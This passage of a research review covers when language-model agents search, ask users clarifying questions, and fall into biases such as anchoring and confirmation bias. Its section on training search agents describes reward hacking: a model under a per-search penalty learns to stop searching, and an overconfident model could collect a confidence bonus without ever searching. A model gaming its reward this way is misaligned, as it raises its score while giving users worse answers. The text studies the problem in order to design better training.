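Models' answers received higher grades on prompts where they didn't search than on prompts where they did. Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are quite good at judging when they can rely on parametric knowledge. The grades suggest that the unsearched prompts were easier, but they don't show that searching wouldn't have helped. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.97 for factuality on the 860 prompts it answered without searching, which leaves room for improvement. Amani and colleagues didn't rerun those prompts with search forced, so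 their experiment can reveal wasted searches but can't directly measure under-searching.

Part of the difference between models comes from the instructions that developers give them. Amani and colleagues took the search instructions of three OpenAI models from unofficial published copies and swapped them between the models. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini. When both models had the same instructions, o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat.

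### Searches that agents fail to make

Asking a model about something that happened after its training ended can reveal when it should have searched but didn't. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. One news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per ten grams in New Delhi. Every question let the model answer that there was not enough information.

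GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the other 152, it replied that it didn't have enough information, although it had a search tool. This is unusually clear evidence of under-searching, because the model identified the gap in its knowledge and nearly always answered correctly when it searched.

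The models are harder to compare because they did not receive the same instructions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell them to search only for current information or for obscure facts outside their knowledge, but a programming error kept this instruction from reaching GPT-5 mini. Mistral Small received it and may have searched too little as a result, although the instruction allowed searches on questions like these.

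The wording of some questions also hinted that a search was needed. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", while only one of the familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1, rewarding them for searching and then answering correctly and penalising most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a hint and 0.58 on those without. An agent may therefore be more likely to search when a traveller asks for the *current* price of a room than when they ask whether the street is quiet, even if building work began there last week.

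Agents also fail to look at material they can already access. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 records of three models working with files and databases. One of them, Granite 4 Small, had to count the customers in a data file and calculate their average age. It read the file and estimated the figures instead of running a short program to calculate them, and failed all 30 attempts. When it had to query a database, it guessed the table names instead of checking them, and succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts. When told to inspect the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30.

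Roig tested older models without extended reasoning, but newer models make similar mistakes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before making the refund, an agent should confirm that it has the right charge, that the charge is a duplicate, and that the rules allow a refund. Each model ran in two software environments, for a total of ten combinations.

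In one set of tasks, the agent had to make several checks and then take a single action. When agents acted, they did so before completing the checks in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the combination. In another set, the agent had to investigate and then change nothing. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of those runs. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code were 39% and 35%.

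The agents' main weakness was gathering the evidence. Once they had it, nine of the ten combinations completed the single action correctly at least 93% of the time. When they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, eight of the ten were right more than 90% of the time.

An agent that skips a check may still refund the correct charge, and the agents could not see the benchmark's list of required checks. By the value-of-information standard, skipping a check counts as under-searching only if the check would have been worth the effort, as looking up a record before moving someone's money usually is. In a further experiment with three of the models, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though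 possibly only after acting.

### What models know about their limits

Models that make these mistakes may still recognize what they don't know. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan took away the search tools, the five products they tested abstained on 43% to 77% of the news questions but on at most 0.5% of the familiar ones. The hints in the wording may also explain some of this difference.

*Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal without relying on recent news. The study gave Qwen3 models of four sizes difficult science questions and let them choose between answering directly and looking for outside information. The models chose to look 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. They could therefore partly predict their own failures, though they may just have noticed that some questions looked hard.

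A model can also have this knowledge and not act on it. Xie and colleagues told six of the models they tested that abstaining was acceptable when a question had no answer, and average abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. With examples of good abstentions added, the average was 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. So the models could recognise that some questions were unanswerable, but still tried to answer them unless told that they could abstain.

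### How training encourages needless searches

Developers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward includes no penalty for searching, so by Good's theorem it is reasonable for the model to search before every answer. This becomes a problem when developers release the model, because searches then cost money and take time.

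*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how this habit developed in a model rewarded only for its final answers. After 50 training steps, the model was searching on nearly every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence to answer.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every search, but the model became less accurate than the one trained without the penalty. Around step 250, it almost stopped searching and its training collapsed. A model can avoid the penalty by not searching, which is much easier than working out which searches it needs. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model improves its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

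A fixed rule also goes out of date during training. Tang and colleagues' model could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so some searches it needed early on were unnecessary later.

### Teaching a model when not to search

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids penalties by training the decision to search separately from the ability to answer. In the first stage, the model attempts each question both from memory and with a search tool, and earns a reward for each correct answer. In the second stage, the trained model attempts each question several times from memory. If at least half of its answers are correct, the researchers label the question as answerable without searching. The model then practises predicting these labels, explaining its reasoning before each prediction. When later asked a question, it first predicts whether it can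 answer from memory, then receives instructions either to do so or to search.

To measure the quality of these decisions, the researchers combined two proportions. Precision is the share of the questions a model answered without searching that it got right. Recall is the share of the questions it could answer from memory on which it actually refrained from searching. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

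A model that always searches scores zero. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training method | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: F1 | Llama: correct answers | Llama: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answers only | 38.1% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Fixed penalty per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.2% | 53.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 39.0% | 60.6% |

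AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the model rewarded only for answers, and lost about two points of accuracy. With the fixed penalty, the model lost four or five points because it often skipped searches it needed.

AdaSearch's decisions were still often wrong. Its precision, the share of decisions to rely on memory that were correct, was 45% for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Some of the wrong decisions may have been harmless, because the researchers counted a search as necessary whenever the model's memory failed, even if searching would have failed too.

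SAAS deals with this case explicitly. For each question, Tang and colleagues have the model make one group of attempts with search and another without. They then sort the question into one of three categories:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, the model doesn't need to search, and every search on that question incurs a penalty.
- If no attempt without search succeeds but at least one with search does, the model needs to search. The penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in any successful attempt.
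- In all other cases, including questions on which every attempt fails, searching incurs no penalty.

They repeat the sorting as the model learns, so the categories reflect what it currently knows. They add the penalties only after accuracy has stopped improving under the ordinary reward, so the model has time to learn how to search before it learns to limit its searches. Even then, the penalties apply only to attempts with a completely correct answer.

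Trained this way, the small Qwen model answered 45.8% of questions correctly, with an average of 1.13 searches per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate competing method, reached 43.6% with 1.89 searches. On a larger version of the model, SAAS was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG, at 48.7% against 49.8%, but made fewer than half as many searches. It still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The small model's accuracy fell to 40.9% when Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the start of training, and to 42.8% when they sorted the questions once at the beginning and never updated the categories.

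*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for acting on its own confidence. Before each step of training, the researchers ask the model separately whether it can answer with confidence. It gets a bonus for answering when its reply leans towards yes and for searching when its reply leans towards no. This allows another kind of reward hacking, in which an overconfident model can get the bonus by always leaning towards yes and never searching. The researchers therefore give the bonus only when the final answer is correct. Without that condition, the average number of searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 and accuracy from 41.7% to 39.6%.

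That safeguard isn't always enough. The fixed penalty in the AdaSearch comparison also applied only to correct answers, and the model still learned to skip searches it needed. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes a reward closer to the value of information, which scores a search by how much the retrieved evidence improves the estimated reliability of the model's conclusions.

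None of these rewards depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. If a model gave the right dose of a drug from memory three times in five, AdaSearch would train it not to look up the dose.

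## Asking for the facts that would change the decision

Some of what an agent needs to know is not on the web. A traveller may have a bad knee that makes stairs painful, and no search for Lisbon hotels will reveal it. The agent has to ask her, and every question takes some of the time and attention she hoped to save by using it.

### Why counting questions misleads

Counting questions is the simplest way to compare how agents ask, but it doesn't distinguish questions that could change a decision from those that couldn't. Suppose an agent has narrowed the choice to two hotels, one of which has no lift. Asking whether the traveller can manage stairs may settle the booking, but asking whether she prefers a bath or a shower can't affect it if both hotels offer both. Rewarding agents for asking more will therefore produce irrelevant questions, and penalising every question will also suppress useful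 ones.

To score a question by its effect on the decision, a researcher has to know which facts the agent lacks, what the best decision is with and without each of them, and how much worse the alternatives are. Nobody can calculate this for most requests. A program called a solver often can for a delivery route or a staff rota, because it searches for the best plan that a set of constraints allows and may prove that no better plan exists. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used solvers in *From Questions to Decisions* to build Ask2Decide, a test of 43 planning tasks in routing, scheduling, staffing and similar work.

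In each task, the agent receives a short request and some records, such as addresses, distances and vehicle capacities. An operator, either a person or a language model playing one, knows things that the records omit or get wrong, such as that a truck broke down this morning or that a carer's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan, and it knows that its first plan counts. A judge then scores the plan under the true conditions. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice, and the judge scores the last version separately.

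The operator answers only questions about a specific object, because otherwise the agent could ask "any other constraints?" and learn every hidden fact at once. This makes the test harder than some real work, where a helpful colleague would answer that question. But a colleague might also forget a carer's lapsed certificate until somebody asks about that carer.

### What a missing fact costs

The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it is worse than the best plan, capped at 1, so a route 10% longer than the best route has a loss of 0.1.

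The price of not knowing a fact h is then its minimax regret:

Δₕ(S) = minₓ max{ loss of x given S, loss of x given S and h }

Here x is a plan and S is the set of other hidden facts that the agent already knows. For each plan, the solver takes the larger of the loss if h is false and the loss if h is true. It then picks the plan for which this larger loss is smallest. The result is the regret that even the most cautious plan risks while the agent doesn't know whether h is true. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and asking about h can't improve the decision.

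One task is to plan a morning's door-to-door rides in two vehicles, keeping the total distance as short as possible. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today its deadline is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. Since an earlier deadline only rules plans out, this means the shortest plan that meets it is 35.3% longer than the shortest plan that ignores it. For an agent that already knows all the other hidden facts, the regret is 0.007, because those facts change the plan so much that meeting the deadline adds only 0.7% to the distance.

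An unwritten 25-minute limit on rides shows the opposite pattern. The regret from not knowing it is 0 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141 for one that knows everything else. Looking only one step ahead therefore fails here too, because an agent that values each fact separately, starting from the records, would never ask about the limit.

Bad news may not be worth asking for if it doesn't change the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the records contain out-of-date prices for two ingredients. When all the other facts are known, correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the regret from using the old price is 0. Correcting the price of maltose lowers the profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and also changes the best blend, so using the old price gives a regret of 0.093.

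Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely a fact is, so a deadline that moves once a year counts as much as one that moves every day. It also depends on the true value of the fact, which the agent doesn't have before it asks. The agent could still get a rough idea of the regret by moving each deadline in its own solver and checking whether the plan changes. Tang and colleagues suggest using a solver to rank possible questions this way.

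### Do agents ask about what matters?

The solver found that many hidden facts were irrelevant, and 95 of them are used as "twins". A twin has the same form as a decisive fact but concerns a different object, and its regret is 0 both on its own and when the agent knows everything else. In the ride task, vehicle 2 also has an early deadline, at 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without it. The wording of the two deadlines doesn't indicate which one matters. An agent that asks about everything should learn twins and decisive facts at the same rate, while an agent that works out what could change its plan should learn more of the decisive facts.

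| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

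The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the decisive facts and 32% to 41% of the twins before their first plan. This slight preference for decisive facts is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 42% to 63% for decisive facts and from 30% to 53% for twins.

Across the four models, between 58% and 98% of first plans could not have been carried out. When the models received every hidden fact at the start, that fell to between 5% and 28%, so they could usually solve the problem once they knew what it was. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because breaking one hidden condition can make a whole plan fail. Each task has about three decisive facts, and an agent with a 50% chance of learning each of three facts would learn all three only one time in eight.

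The number of questions is a poor guide to the quality of the plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 50% more questions than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its first plans were infeasible on 81% of tasks, compared with 79% for Gemini. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

Scoring only the final plan would have hidden most of this. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan failed, so it can recover by trial and error. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking almost no questions. The other three models' losses started far apart and ended within 0.03 of one another.

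### Who answers the questions

How well an agent recovers also depends on the person who rejects its plan. Researchers usually have a language model play that person, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of conversations. To check this substitution, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They compared these people with two simulators, one given only the hidden facts and the rules for answering, and another adjusted to match the human replies.

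| | People | Ordinary simulator | Adjusted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that withhold the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Loss of final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

After a wrong plan, people often replied only that it was wrong, while the ordinary simulator nearly always supplied the missing fact. An agent tested on that simulator can skip the questions, submit a bad plan and wait for the correction. First plans were infeasible in 48.5% of sessions with the simulator, compared with 32.9% of sessions with people, but final plans were infeasible slightly less often, in 6.1% compared with 7.6%. A developer who relied on the simulator could therefore underestimate an agent's first plans and overestimate its final ones.

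The adjusted simulator sounds more like a person, but the differences in final loss are too small to show that it gives more accurate scores. The participants were also not real dispatchers. They read the hidden facts from notes, and the software checked each plan for them. A real dispatcher with years of experience might volunteer more information or lose patience sooner.

### Pricing a question before asking it

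A solver can calculate a question's value because it knows the hidden facts, but an agent at work has to estimate it. Dong and colleagues' method weighs the gain from asking against the user's effort, and a language model supplies nearly all the numbers. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, then re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each answer. The method then calculates each question's value, subtracts a fixed penalty for the user's effort, and asks the best question. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, the agent acts without asking.

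The method's largest gain came in a guessing game in which Gemini 2.5 Flash identified animals and diagnosed diseases. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal identification.

| Cost per question | Best hand-tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

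At the two highest costs, the method did worse than the best alternative, which in the last row was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost, so it would not expect to do worse than by asking nothing. The model therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes were most serious.

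The experiments also used prepared questions with fixed answer choices, so they tested whether the method picks well from a list, not whether the model can think of the right question. They treated every question as an equal burden on the user, although a user probably minds the tenth more than the first.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a method that lets the model write its own clarifying questions and penalizes the words the user has to read and write. In a test on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a version that chose questions by expected information gain and a rule of asking until uncertainty had fallen far enough were both about as accurate as REVOIR, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

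REVOIR also planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It beat a policy of always asking by about six points, but only when its instructions included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched that policy while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Much of its advantage therefore came from knowing what people tend to want, which reduces what an agent needs to ask.

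REVOIR also considers what a correction would reveal. When a simulated user could correct a wrong answer, it was the only method tested that relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Relying on corrections is sensible when a mistake does little harm, as with a draft email, but it depends on the user noticing the mistake, and the traveller may not find out about the stairs until she arrives.

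### When several agents need the same person

A fixed penalty per question is even less realistic when one person supervises several agents, since one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack one specification. Each agent can search old orders for it, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

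Repeated failure makes further searching less attractive. If the specification is in the records with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p and α both at one half, this chance falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. But an agent with other work to do may do better to ask the manager early and carry on with that work while it waits. It can also keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the manager reads it.

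Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question by that agent's situation alone can always be optimal, because the best order also depends on the rest of the queue. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know p and α and that the manager is always right. In practice, an agent would have to estimate both probabilities, so the calibration problem applies here too.

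### Training a model to ask better questions

Calculating the value of every question takes many calls to the model. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead train a model to ask well without the calculation. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards each question by its counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

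The probabilities come from a copy of the model that is not updated during training. If a reply raises the copy's probability for the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. Unlike expected information gain, this measure is positive only when the correct answer becomes more probable, and a misleading reply can make it negative.

One test question asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, received the same question again and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure.

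The gain rewards good questions but can't penalise a model for not asking. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions about financial tables. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

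| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the reward for ambiguity | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Both, without freezing the copy | 0.607 | 23% | 10% |

If the copy is not frozen, the model being trained scores its own questions, and the scoring standard changes as it learns. Training this way gave worse results than leaving out the information gain, though each result comes from a single training run.

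The model asks about 26% of clear requests. Because only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its questions go to users who had already been clear. The reward represents the user's effort only as the flat 0.3 and does not account for the seriousness of a mistake. Training also requires data in which someone has marked the ambiguous requests and supplied the correct answers, as well as a simulated user who knows the intended meaning and cooperates.

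### Paying for help at a loss

A developer could try to avoid these problems by stating the penalty for asking a question and letting the model decide whether to ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models with downloadable weights could make this decision. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, a model could answer alone or consult an expert whose accuracy was stated in the instructions. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, and consulting the expert deducted points. The model should therefore consult the expert only if the expert's accuracy minus the deduction exceeds the model's own chance of being right. The researchers estimated that chance separately, using the model's calibrated confidence.

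At the highest penalty for consulting the expert, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. Consulting was therefore always the worse choice, but the models still did it on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Four of the models consulted more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points, when the penalty for waiting rose from 0 to 0.1 points. When consulting carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consulting by at least 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was 5.6.

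All seven models consulted more often when they were less confident, but they had trouble combining confidence with price. In a separate exercise with explicit numbers, they chose the better option 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, and 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when the instructions included each option's expected score. However, adding those scores to the instructions for real questions made the models' own answers less accurate in the three models tested.

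In a further test with eight models, You and colleagues used a short formula, instead of the model itself, to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. The formula earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices, which supports calculating the value of a question explicitly, as REVOIR does. But it did just as well when the researchers replaced the model's stated confidence on each question with its average accuracy over many questions, so the price alone may have determined most of the choices.

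## How first guesses, result order and failed work bend a search

Suppose the traveller mentions that a friend once recommended a hotel by the river. The agent now has a first guess before it starts searching. It can look for reviews that praise the hotel's quiet, or for complaints that would rule it out. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, and a classic psychology experiment on it examined how people choose tests for their guesses.

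### A rule about three numbers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

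Most students guessed a narrower rule, typically that the numbers go up by two. A student with that guess might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the real rule, and so will every other set that goes up by two. To find her mistake, she has to try a set that doesn't fit her guess, such as 2, 4, 7, and learn that it fits the real rule too.

Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six who were right and 0.24 among the 22 who first announced a wrong rule. The six also tried more sets before announcing anything, 8 on average compared with 3.7 for the 22. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

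*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the task for language models. Each game starts with a set that fits four rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 are all prime, include at least one prime, are all positive, and never increase. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes a set, and learns whether that set fits the hidden rule. The model succeeds if any of its guesses is correct. The paper tests eight models from 2024 and 2025 but reports them as eleven, because three played both with and without extended reasoning before each reply.

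Under ordinary instructions, all eleven setups proposed fewer sets that contradicted their current guess than sets that fitted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Higher ratios generally went with more success, as they had among Wason's students, but Qwen3-32B was an exception. Extended reasoning raised its success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

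Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model must pick one feature of the example, imagine a set that is opposite in that respect, and test it. Under Dual-Goal, the model must look for two rules at once, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't.

| Average success | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
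|---|---|---|---|
| Six setups with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five setups without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is the average for the two instructions in the top row. Without extended reasoning, one instruction helped slightly and the other made results worse.

Training can also teach the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate the tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, without showing it the instruction. Its success rate rose from 41% to 64%. On a different puzzle, where the model must work out which objects switch on a machine, the rate rose from 57% to 77%. The smaller Qwen3-8B barely improved on the second puzzle.

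Running more tests that contradict the current guess doesn't always help much, however. In a separate check, the researchers gave three models a list of twelve candidate rules and told them that all twelve were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rose by two points at most. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the small gain to the easier task. A model that can see the candidates may also be able to choose a test that separates them, whether or not that test contradicts its current guess.

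### When looking for support is sound

Klayman and Ha (1987) use the term positive testing for testing cases that fit one's guess. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, they argue that people who do this are not necessarily avoiding disproof. Whether positive testing can expose a mistake depends on how the guess differs from the truth. They give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise.

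| What actually works | How the manufacturer can discover the mistake |
|---|---|
| Any visual medium | Only by trying something other than television |
| Anything humorous | By trying either |
| Prime-time television only | Only by trying television |

Wason's task is like the first row, because the typical guess lies entirely inside the true rule. He designed it that way. In ordinary life a searcher seldom knows which row she is in, but she can often estimate how common the thing she is looking for is. Let t be the share of cases that really have the property, and suppose her guess picks out the same share. Then

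P(positive test exposes a mistake) = P(negative test exposes a mistake) × (1 − t) / t

where a negative test is one that tries a case the guess excludes. If fewer than half of all cases have the property, positive tests are more likely to expose a mistake.

Suppose that 10 of 100 hotels are quiet, and the agent guesses that the quiet ones are the 10 whose rooms face a courtyard, but only 6 of those are quiet. If the agent checks a courtyard hotel, it has a 4 in 10 chance of discovering that its guess is wrong. If it checks one of the other 90, it has a 4 in 90 chance, because only 4 of them are quiet. Checking a courtyard hotel, which is the positive test, is therefore nine times as likely to expose the mistake.

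Positive testing is sound when the property is uncommon and the guess covers about the right number of cases. In Wason's task, the guess covers too few. About one in six sets of three numbers fits the actual rule, which is increasing order, but far fewer fit the guess that the numbers go up by exactly two.

What to check also depends on which mistakes would do the most harm. Klayman and Ha point out that a personnel director who dreads hiring someone incompetent should examine the applicants she considers competent, while someone trying to contain a serious infection should look for missed cases among people who tested negative. The traveller needs only one quiet room and loses little if the agent overlooks others, so the agent should mostly check the hotels it is inclined to recommend. It still has to check them in a way that could reveal problems, which a hotel's own website is unlikely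 to mention.

This objection applies to some of Jhaveri and colleagues' games. If the hidden rule is "exactly two odd numbers" and the model guesses "at least one odd number", it can discover its mistake only by trying sets that fit its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. A low ratio is therefore a sign of poor testing in many of the games, but not all.

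The objection also helps explain Dual-Goal. Klayman and Ha report that people given a version of Wason's task with two rules, DAX and MED, did much better, though they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the two rules as separate guesses and looked for examples of each. If someone tries a set she expects to be MED and it turns out to be DAX, she learns that her DAX rule is too narrow, even though she wasn't trying to disprove it.

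### Ten agents in made-up worlds

In the number game, a model receives a clear yes or no after every test. An agent searching the web has to find evidence, choose what to open and decide what to believe, and it can go wrong at any of these stages. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* examines each stage separately. The researchers generated 1,000 small worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 documents. The documents were about invented people and events, so that what the models had learned in training would be of little use. The researchers gave ten models one tool to search by keyword and another to open documents. Each search returned up to three titles with snippets of about nine words.

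The study uses matched controls. The researchers give the same model the same question and documents more than once, changing only the order of the results, the record of earlier work or the user's opening message. Differences in the agent's behaviour therefore can't come from one question being harder than another.

The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long, and a snippet often showed the answer before the agent opened anything. The agents also had only 3, 8 or 12 tool calls, depending on the experiment. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller in a long search through real web pages.

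### The first result on the page

For one question, the agent had to find out who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents in that fictional world supported the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two supported a wrong one, Maren Morrow. The first page of results showed one document for each name and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the positions of the two relevant documents and gave the agent three tool calls. They treat an effect of position as a form of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one sees first.

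Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the misleading document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. Claude Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate. When the prompt instead contained the full text of all five relevant documents, order had a detectable effect on only one model, Qwen3-Next, with a difference of 7.5 points.

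Active searching may not fully explain this difference. An agent that receives all five documents can see that three support one name and two support the other, but an agent that uses one call to search and two to open the relevant results sees only one document for each name and may let their order break the tie. Many agents declined to choose, including GLM-5, which did so in 89% of the search trials and about two-thirds of the trials where it had all the evidence. Its high rate in the search trials helps explain why the effect was small for that model. If the order were random, breaking ties by position would be no worse than tossing a coin, but an outsider who controlled the order could decide the answer.

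Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found a related pattern in a test that involved no searching. The model gpt-oss-120B ignored a suggested number when estimating a real quantity but followed it almost completely when the quantity was invented. Bose notes that this may be a rational use of the only information available. Experiments set in invented worlds may therefore exaggerate how easily an agent is swayed on familiar subjects. They better match obscure or recent subjects, which agents have the most reason to look up.

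The two models also went wrong at different stages. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct document in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time, or 37% after the researchers removed some miscounted responses. MiniMax opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Opening one more document would probably have helped Opus 5, but MiniMax mostly went wrong after opening the correct one.

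### Ten steps down a dead end

People often persist with something that is failing because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. To look for something similar in agents, the researchers used questions that could only be answered by following a chain of documents. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads through the curator's delegation to the answer, while another chain leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

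Before the agent began, the researchers inserted ten finished searches along the wrong chain into its record, as if the agent had made them. They counted the agent as changing strategy if at least one of its own searches then returned mostly documents from the right chain.

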